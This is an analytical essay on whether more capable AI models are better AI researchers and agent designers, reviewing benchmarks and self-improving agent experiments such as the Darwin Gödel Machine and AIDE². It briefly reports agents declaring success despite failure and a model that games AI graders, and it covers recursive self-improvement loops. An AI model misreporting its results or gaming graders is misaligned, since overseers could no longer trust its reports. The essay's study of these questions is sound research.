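Culture is the more serious difficulty, and Yudkowsky's paper discusses it. *Homo sapiens* has had brains of roughly the present size for about 300,000 years, but for nearly all that time the best human designs were stone tools, spears and shelters. Computers are about 80 years old. Human design capacity therefore grew enormously with little change in the brain, because people inherited what earlier generations had worked out. On this view, the great gap between the two species comes largely from one change, the ability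 to accumulate knowledge.

That does not make individual intelligence irrelevant. A chimpanzee that grows up in a human home, surrounded by human culture, does not become an engineer. A simple model shows how the two explanations can combine. Suppose that each generation passes on a fraction *r* of what it knows and discovers *c* new things. The stock of knowledge then settles at

$$K = \frac{c}{1-r}$$

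With *c* = 1, a species that passes on 90 percent of its knowledge ends up with a stock of 10, while one that passes on 99 percent ends up with 100. A species that is 10 percent better at learning from its elders thus becomes ten times as knowledgeable, even though its members discover no more.

If the gap between chimpanzees and people arose this way, it is a poor guide to what a further increase in intelligence would do. Writing and printing already let people keep most of what they learn, so a more intelligent successor could not repeat the jump from 10 to 100 by forgetting less. It would have to make discoveries faster, and in the model, once nothing is lost, a 10 percent rise in *c* makes knowledge grow only 10 percent faster. Yudkowsky's argument requires some of the gap to come from individual people being better at solving problems. Some of it surely does, but we cannot tell how much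 by comparing two species that also differ in their hands, speech and social lives.

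## Whether more capable AI models are better at AI research

AI models are easier to compare than people because an experimenter can give each model the same task, tools and time. A fair test of designers would also require the same training, but every company trains its models differently and keeps most of the details secret.

The comparison needs a measure of each model's general intelligence as well as its skill at AI research. A single measure of intelligence makes sense only if models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

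### A general factor in benchmark scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To see how much a single score leaves out, its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation among models. That sum accounted for about half the variance, roughly the share that *g* accounts for in human mental tests.

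The weights were all positive and fairly similar. The highest, 0.30, went to a test of difficult science questions. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, had a weight of 0.26. This kind of AI research task therefore correlates with the general factor about as closely as other tests do. However, many models had not taken every test, and Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models, which can make the general factor look stronger than it is.

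Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found strong positive correlations between 14 benchmarks across 39 models from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.73 means that the better of two models on one benchmark is also better on another about 77 percent of the time.

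Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies for the same reason, because both increase with age. Statisticians can correct for this with a partial correlation. If *x* is a model's general score, *y* its score on AI research and *t* its release date, the correlation between *x* and *y* after allowing for *t* is

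$$r_{xy\cdot t} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xt}\,r_{yt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xt}^2)(1-r_{yt}^2)}}$$

If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.85 with release date, their partial correlation after controlling for release date is only 0.28. But this correction may remove too much. If newer models are better at research because they are more intelligent, controlling for release date hides part of the effect of intelligence, just as comparing inventors with the same education does.

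Models released at about the same time provide a cleaner comparison. The GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including alignment, software engineering and recursive self-improvement. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall in November but was bad at software engineering. This is closer to Thorstad's cleverer colleague than any of the historical cases, because one benchmark measures both broad and narrow ability. But software engineering is only part of AI research, and one model is weak evidence of a general tendency.

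### Tests in which models do AI research

In most tests of AI research, an agent (a model that can use tools and run programs) edits code to raise a score. MLE-Bench uses past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, so testers can rank an agent's entry against human entries. FML-Bench uses realistic research code, with problems such as privacy, robustness and learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. In PostTrainBench, agents carry out the later stages of a language model's training.

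More capable models don't always do better when money is limited. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed budget for each task, which had to cover both the model's fees and the cost of running its solutions. The tasks included training models and improving other agents' harnesses. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, matched or slightly beat the more expensive models they tried.

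A cheap model can outperform an expensive one on the same budget by making more attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time for the expensive model and 10 percent of the time for the cheap one. If the budget pays for two expensive attempts or ten cheap ones, the expensive model has a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and the cheap model has a 65 percent chance. The expensive model is therefore better per attempt but worse per dollar. Both measures are legitimate, and AI companies have good reason to care about performance per dollar because they never have enough computing power for all their ideas.

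Benchmarks of this kind also mix programming skill with judgement about what to try. An AI system needs little judgement to rerun the code behind a published paper, because the paper already specifies the experiments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that AI systems reproduced papers' results about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and achieved near-perfect scores fifteen months later. That improvement is impressive engineering but weak evidence that AI systems can judge which experiments are worth running.

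### Measuring taste by the computing power it saves

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and interpret the results, apart from how well they code. A separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or after 120 hours in total.

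For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding model, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts worked on each task, and they spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

Jaffe and Sherburn define taste by how little computing power a researcher needs:

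$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{computing time the model needs to reach it}}$$

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a given score and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The multiplier almost directly measures how many trials good judgement saves.

Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because it set their average over six runs against the best human attempt. On the other hand, Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which much real research lacks.

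Opus 5.5 and another Claude model, Fable 5.1, refused to do one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data rather than failures, which fits Chalmers's distinction between having a capacity and using it. On the other seven tasks, Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.25 and Fable 5.1 had 1.68, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that Fable 5.1 could easily be the better of the two. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not come first, despite its almost perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

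From 2023 to 2026, newer leading models had much better taste than older ones. How fast taste improved depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the taste multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored each model's final result on a scale where a weak starting solution is 0 and the best expert's is 1. This score doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. At these rates, the taste multiplier would grow by a factor of 8 in nine months, and the final score by a factor of about 1.5.

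A modest improvement in the product can correspond to a large reduction in the work needed to produce it, because research usually brings diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to the final score. If a model scores 1.3 and the expert scores 1, the expert would need three doublings, or eight times the computing time, to match the model.

The proportionality thesis is about how good a designer's best product is, so the final score matches it more closely than the multiplier, which matters more for speed. TasteVal's results therefore favour the claim that more capable models are better at AI research, but they give less support to proportionate gains than the three-month doubling time suggests.

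### Claude's share of Anthropic's work

AI companies can also measure the share of their research that AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

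The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If those models tend to give Claude too much credit, the estimated share is too high, but this bias would have had to grow a lot in six months to explain the rise. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures.

The share could rise 26-fold without Claude becoming 26 times as good. If the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve and Claude leads every task below some level of difficulty, going from the easiest 1 percent to the easiest 26 percent is an improvement of 1.7 standard deviations, which is large but not absurd. Staff may also have become more willing to let Claude lead, or built better tools for it. The share measures how much work Claude does, so it is only indirect evidence of how well Claude does it.

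The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test closer to judgement. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Models became more capable in general during those five months, so the increase fits the claim that smarter models choose better experiments. But the test measures only agreement with people, so it cannot show when a model's judgement has become better than theirs.

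### Ten alignment failures

AI has most clearly outperformed human researchers in work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training).

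The agents had to propose training methods and data that improved the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general abilities. The best methods greatly reduced the failures and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used. They beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

This is design in the relevant sense, because the agents were changing how another AI model behaves. But they made models better behaved, not more intelligent, and they worked on problems that benchmarks could already measure. An agent can try a training method, see the score and try again, so persistence and many trials help, and a method that has survived many rounds of testing has an advantage over even a very good untested idea.

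The study also compared AI with people. Researchers would have to repeat the work with models of different general ability, giving each the same number of trials, to show that greater intelligence was responsible. TasteVal comes closer because it tested 20 models under the same limits.

### Choosing between research proposals

Models have done much worse at judging ideas before anyone tries them. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) tested whether leading models could predict which papers would gather citations fastest, and found them quite bad at it. The write-up acknowledges that citations are a doubtful measure of quality.

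*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experts' preferences instead. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored research proposals by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences 77 percent of the time.

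The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the worst about 41 percent. Fable 5 did narrowly better than chance, and the other 18 scored close enough to 50 percent that they could have been guessing. Performance on TASTE did not clearly improve over roughly the period in which the multiplier on TasteVal was doubling every three months.

The simplest explanation is that even very capable models judge research proposals poorly, but a test with 92 questions is noisy. If 19 models had guessed independently at random, the best would have scored about 60 percent on average and the worst about 40, almost exactly the range that Baig and colleagues found. Fable 5 probably had some skill, because its score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it rated proposals one at a time.

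The scores are even noisier than they would be with 92 independent questions, because the pairs contain only 50 proposals, and one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. A model that was consistently wrong about two such proposals and guessed on everything else could score 39 percent. A low score may reflect strong disagreement with the experts about a few proposals rather than worse judgement in general.

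The way the proposals were made also put models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 wrote many proposals for each question and selected the best over several rounds, which removed many that a model could easily recognise as bad. The remaining differences in quality are ones that Opus 4.6 missed, and other models may well miss them too. A model's judgement therefore explains less of the variation among these proposals than it would among unselected ones, just as intelligence explains less among people who are all clever.

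Some errors came from biases that have little to do with intelligence. Models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Showing models examples of the experts' preferences helped some but not others, and often led them to rely on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

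It is also unclear how well the experts judged the proposals. Before the discussions and the selection of confident answers, they agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. About a quarter of their disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and another fifth from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Nobody carried out the proposals, so we don't know whether the experts or the models picked the better ones.

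TASTE gives reason to doubt that general capability brings every skill a researcher needs, but it is not a good measure of the correlation between capability and research skill. Nearly every model scores close to chance on it, which can hide differences among models, just as a test with a low ceiling hides differences among the most able children.

### Research without a score to raise

Other evidence suggests that models have more trouble with work that has no clear score. Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a chain of six AI agents try to produce four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the experiments. The fourth led to a paper at an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. The recurring problems included weak taste in experimental design and declaring success despite obvious failure. Models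 have improved a lot since then, January 2026, but these problems remain.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Hong's workplace, the organisation that compiles the Capabilities Index. None met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of the index. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". According to Mowshowitz, it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and seems good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

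That is one writer's impression, but it resembles Chalmers's worry that intelligence might correlate more with calculation than with wisdom. It would also explain why a model could do well on an automatically scored benchmark and badly on TASTE. A researcher who is brilliant at reaching targets and poor at choosing them can still be very useful to someone with good judgement, but is less likely to be able to design the next generation of models alone.

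### Mathematics and AI research

Mathematics shows how far intelligence can go when results are easy to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, and had already helped solve longstanding open problems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists other results by AI systems, including a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid.

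The results in AI research are less impressive. On TasteVal, the best model beats strong human experts by a factor of about two in computing time, and on several other tests models do worse than people. These results could mean that mathematical ability does not transfer well to AI design.

But the two fields differ in ways that would produce such a gap even if ability transferred perfectly. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with near certainty, so an AI system can test a huge number of attempts. An AI experiment often requires training a model. If each experiment on TasteVal takes two hours of computing, the budget allows only 20, and more thinking can't increase that number. The results can also be ambiguous, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

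Success in AI research also looks different from success in mathematics, where a single proof can settle a famous problem. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's level, or possibly a sixth, mostly through many small improvements. An AI system that was as good at AI research as Astra is at mathematics might produce many such improvements without any of them attracting wide attention.

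The gap between the fields is therefore weak evidence against the link. It does show that the same increase in intelligence can have very different effects depending on how expensive trials are, and in AI design they are expensive.

### Do companies train for AI research directly?

Even a perfect correlation between general capability and skill at AI research would not show that general capability causes the skill. A company with more money and computing power can give its models better training in everything, including AI research, so its models would lead in both.

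Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor, both of which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work to improve each one.

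Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others broad ones. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary text from the web and soon beat specialised programs at many language tasks, which is the best evidence that broad training can improve many skills at once. It is less clear that broad training can improve skill at AI research without any material on the subject, since the web contains a lot of code and many papers about machine learning.

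After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a small second pattern, which it named "Claudiness". Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on programming by agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI considers it a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. It thinks companies' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, though that training could also improve other skills.

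AI research is an obvious skill to train models in. Companies want it for their own use, many of the tasks can be scored, and the programming it requires also sells well. TasteVal's tasks are new and secret, so models cannot have memorised the answers, but companies may still have trained them on similar problems.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could take copies of one model, give some of them extra training in subjects such as mathematics, law and biology, and compare how well all the copies design AI experiments. If the broadly trained copies did better, general intelligence would explain part of the correlation across commercial models. If only practice at machine learning helped, the correlation would mostly reflect what companies choose to teach their models.

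The second result would count against the thesis as a claim about intelligence, but it would not rule out an explosion. Developers could still train each generation for AI research, which amounts to Chalmers's suggestion of replacing intelligence with a more specific ability. But in a contingent world, Epoch AI writes, every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark "must be paid for", and a model that got better at mathematics or law would be no better at designing its successor.

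## Whether better AI agents build better agents

Some AI agents can rewrite their own code or that of other agents. Experimenters can therefore score the same agent on tasks (Chalmers's G) and on the agents it produces (his G′). Such experiments are the most direct tests of the proportionality thesis so far, but they cover only a small part of AI design.

An agent consists of a model and a harness. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, describe a loop that most of the experiments share. An agent proposes a change to the current system, a test scores the result, and a rule decides whether to keep it. The next round starts from what the rule kept. If *A* is the system and *t* the round, then

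$$A_{t+1} = R\big(A_t,\; F(P(A_t))\big)$$

where *P* proposes a change, *F* attaches a score to it and *R* decides.

In most of these experiments the harness changes but the model's weights stay fixed, so the model's knowledge does not grow. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) therefore describes the work on self-improving coding agents as a search for better harness designs. Zhou and colleagues mention one exception, SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material and receives a reward if the training improves its performance. A better harness can greatly improve an agent, but people who design AI systems also have to train the models.

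### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about most changes to a modern AI agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests. The paper's system tries out changes to its own methods, as EURISKO did, but writes them in an ordinary programming language.

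The first agent ran on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each of 80 rounds then produced a new agent.

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which creates a child.
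4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more.
5. The program adds every child that can still edit code to the archive, even if its score is low.

The chance of picking a parent depends on its score α, between 0 and 1, and on how many working children *n* it already has. It is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has three working children has a weight of 0.125. An agent with no children that solves 40 percent of its tasks has a weight of 0.27, so the program is about twice as likely to pick the second agent.

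On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves tools for editing part of a file and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. The harness from the SWE-bench run also raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19 to 59.5 percent. The harness from the Polyglot run raised that model's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent.

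Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the initial agent did all the rewriting, though it could still build on the best agents in the archive. This version scored 39 percent on SWE-bench and 28 percent on 50 Polyglot tasks, compared with 50 and 38 percent for the full system. Of the 80 agents each version produced, 32.5 percent could still edit code in this version, compared with 51.3 percent in the full system.

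So the agents that had become better at coding were also better at rewriting agents. The gap is probably not due to chance, because three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. The comparison is less favourable per dollar, since a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and a run with the fixed improver cost about $10,000. But the fixed improver's gains had tapered off early, so more money might not have helped it much.

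The agents mainly got better at carrying out changes. The suggestions came from o1, which stayed the same, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether better agents have better ideas for improving agents. It also tests the link where it is most likely to hold, since the agents' tasks and the rewriting are both programming.

Zhang and colleagues call it a key assumption that agents with higher coding scores are better at modifying themselves. Some of their own results suggest that the score is an imperfect guide to this ability. When the program always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, it reached only 39.7 percent on SWE-bench. Two of the best agent's ancestors had also scored worse than their own parents.

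### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) tested whether better agents build better agents by comparing agents' scores with those of their descendants. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that scored poorly, while some mediocre agents had descendants that scored well.

Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade, a term that Wang and colleagues take from Julian Huxley. They define an agent's "clade-metaproductivity" as the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. Nobody knows this in advance, so they estimate it by pooling the test results of the agent and all its descendants so far:

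$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}} = \frac{\text{tasks passed in the clade}}{\text{tasks passed in the clade} + \text{tasks failed in the clade}}$$

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tasks and its two children pass 15 and 12. Agent B passes only 20, but its children pass 30 and 28. A has the higher score, 0.60 compared with 0.40, but B has the higher estimate, 0.52 compared with 0.38, because the estimate combines an agent's results with its children's. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually rewrite B next. Its choice is partly random, so it sometimes picks agents with few test results.

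After each search, Wang and colleagues found the best score among each agent's descendants and calculated how well the method's guide had predicted it. They left the branch containing that best descendant out of the pooled estimate, which would otherwise have included part of the result it was meant to predict. They also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent, for comparison. The table gives more weight to agents with more test results.

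| Method | Guide for choosing a parent | Correlation on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Pooled results of the clade | 0.778 | 0.626 |

The advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller when every agent counts equally. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues report unweighted correlations of 0.512 for the pooled results, 0.444 for SICA and 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, the correlation for the pooled results is even higher without the weights, at 0.873.

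An agent's own score is therefore a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, but the true link between coding skill and design skill could be much stronger than these correlations suggest. An agent that can solve half of such tasks will often score 6 points too high or too low by chance on a sample of 60. If the agents' true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, this noise alone would lower a true correlation of 0.5 to a measured 0.31. The agents also share a model and differ only in their harnesses, so their abilities span a narrow range, which weakens correlations, as it does among clever people.

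The descendant measure also differs from design capacity because it credits an agent with improvements that its remote descendants made, while Chalmers's G′ would count only what the agent could create itself. For example, the initial agent is the ancestor of every other agent in the search, so its best descendant is the best of those agents, even though its own score is usually among the lowest.

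Selecting agents by the new measure produced better agents. All three methods began with an agent that solved 40 percent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and were allowed 800 test attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 and SICA 50, though SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 attempts. On Polyglot, where all three began at 20.3 percent, they reached 30.5, 27.1 and 25.4 percent, respectively.

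These gains are in the expected direction on both benchmarks, but the SWE-bench lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only two tasks out of 60. The saving in computing time was larger, 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231 on SWE-bench, but some of it came from running rewrites and tests in parallel. In a longer search with 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks, the best agent's score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent, and from 34.8 to 40.1 percent on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used.

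Researchers have since changed other parts of the loop. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how agents from different lines handled the same task and uses the differences to guide rewrites. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that reached 78.3 percent on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, but it used a different model, so the score does not measure how much better its search was.

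### Skill at a task and skill at improvement

Outside coding, there is less reason to expect an agent's skill at its task to help it improve agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry, which would not necessarily make it better at changing its own code. In the paper's system, a single program, called a hyperagent, contains a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the task agent and can also rewrite itself.

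The first experiment combined two kinds of task: predicting whether conferences had accepted AI papers, and writing reward functions, which specify what behaviour training should reinforce, for a simulated four-legged robot. The median score on new test tasks over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71 for the papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 for the robot. When the initial meta agent did all the rewriting, the scores were 0 and 0.21. Agents that could improve the meta agent therefore did better outside coding too.

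The team then measured skill at improvement separately, in a field new to the agents. An improver got 50 attempts to produce a better grader of answers to olympiad mathematics problems, and could not change itself during the test. Its result was the best new grader's score minus the starting grader's score. Combining old and new parts let the team see which part of an evolved hyperagent produced the gain.

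| Meta agent | Task agent at the start | Median gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.00 |
| Initial | Evolved on papers and robots | 0.10 |
| Evolved on papers and robots | Initial | 0.62 |
| Evolved on papers and robots | Evolved on papers and robots | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, which had written tools for tracking scores and storing lessons from earlier attempts. In one stored note, it wrote that the version that judged papers most accurately was too harsh, and suggested combining it with a more balanced one. Practices like these help with almost any kind of research and require no knowledge of mathematics.

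The initial and evolved hyperagents both started with scores of about zero at grading mathematics, but differed enormously in how well they could produce graders. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine hand-adapted to papers and robots had become good at those tasks, with scores of 0.59 and 0.35, but produced no improvement when used to improve mathematics graders. An agent can therefore become better at its tasks without becoming a better designer in general, which is the kind of separation Thorstad and Walsh have in mind.

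The size of the effect is misleading, though. The initial grader scored zero only because its answers were not in the required format, so an improver could gain a great deal at once by fixing the format. With 200 attempts and meta agents that could change themselves, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.61 and those with evolved parts reached 0.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evolved meta agents were clearly faster, but they may not have been able to produce better graders in the end.

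The experiment also compares one narrow skill with another, so it leaves open whether broader intelligence would carry over to improvement.

### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

AIDE², which Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI presented in September 2026, is closer to AI research than the coding experiments are. It rewrites an agent that improves other programs, including ones that train models. In the inner loop, this research agent spends a fixed budget on each of a set of AI research tasks, trying out changes to a program and choosing one to submit. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite if the new agent's average grade beats the best so far.

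The grades come from data that the research agent never sees, so it cannot raise them just by fitting its solutions to the visible tests. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade scored higher than the best agent on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones.

In one eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

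Seven successes may sound like steady progress, but a series of noisy grades sets new records even if nothing improves. If 100 equally good agents receive grades that differ only by chance, the expected number of new records after the first grade is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{100}\approx 4.2$$

Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites, which makes the average over the three runs 4.3. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore almost no evidence of real improvement. Results on four outside benchmarks are much better evidence, because the system didn't use them to decide which rewrites to keep. The table gives average scores with their standard errors.

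| Agent | ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | FML-Bench (research code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Agent from step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
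| Human-engineered agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both discovered agents clearly outperform the initial one. They also beat the human-engineered agent by a wide margin on ALE-Bench and match it on FML-Bench. The seemingly impressive forecasting result comes from three attempts at a single task.

Many of the changes concern how the agent manages its trials. The initial agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, while the final one keeps several strategies going and regularly tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also reads a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the whole history, which makes its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and leaves more of the budget for trials.

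A better harness can make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per attempt, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the initial one. On MLE-Bench, however, the final harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

The human-engineered agent did all the rewriting in the main run, using the model Claude Opus 4.7. The run therefore shows that an AI agent can build a research agent better than itself, but not whether the better agent would also be a better builder.

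### Making the discovered agent the improver

Srikanth and colleagues tested this in an "ignition test", reasoning that progress can accelerate only if a discovered agent is better at improving agents than its creator is. The agent from step 47 did the rewriting in three new runs, and the human-engineered agent did it in three others. All six runs started from the step-47 agent's code and lasted 50 steps.

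The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent as the improver and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. The discovered agent may have been faster, since it got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-engineered agent took about 40. But the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive on both speed and final quality.

Grades in this experiment are noisy. A research agent that repeats the same task will try different ideas and end up with a different solution, and the grade for a given solution can vary too. The outer loop picks the highest of many grades, which favours lucky agents. If 100 agents all deserve a grade of 0.70 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of them will get about 0.725. The system will build on that agent and may reject a later one that deserves 0.72. In the actual runs, some rejected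 rewrites were only 0.004 to 0.007 below the best grade, which is within the noise.

More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but each run takes a lot of computation because grading every proposed rewrite requires a whole set of research projects. Suppose that final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that the discovered agent's true advantage is 0.005. With three runs per improver, the standard error of the difference is 0.008, which is larger than the advantage. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the advantage at the usual level of significance, the team would need about 63 runs per improver, or 126 in total. At the main run's pace, a run of 50 steps takes about four days, so 126 of them would take more than 500 days one after another, or a great deal of computing power in parallel.

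All of the runs may also have ended near the highest grade that any harness can get from Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks within the budget, since the main run ended at 0.778, almost the same grade as both sets of new runs. In that case, even a much better improver would finish at about the same grade. The test therefore doesn't support the claim that better research agents are better at building research agents, but it is only weak evidence against it.

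### What a decisive experiment would need

None of these experiments varies the improver's intelligence in the relevant sense, because the rewriting agents within each search share a model and differ only in their harnesses. A better test would take several models of clearly different ability, measured on many tasks other than programming and AI research. Each model would use the same harness to rewrite the same starting agent.

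The improvers should have the same number of attempts in one set of runs and the same budget in another, since a cheap model can make up for weaker judgement with more trials. They should also stay fixed during each run, as in the *Hyperagents* test on mathematics grading, so that the result reflects the improver's own ability, not its descendants'. Each improver would need dozens of runs unless the differences were large. The final agents should then attempt new tasks that are hard enough that the best agents don't all score near the maximum.

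If the more intelligent models produced better agents, that would support the claim that smarter agents are better designers. To test whether the gains are proportionate, the experimenters would have to use the resulting agents as the next improvers and repeat this for several generations. They would also have to count generations or agree on a scale in advance.

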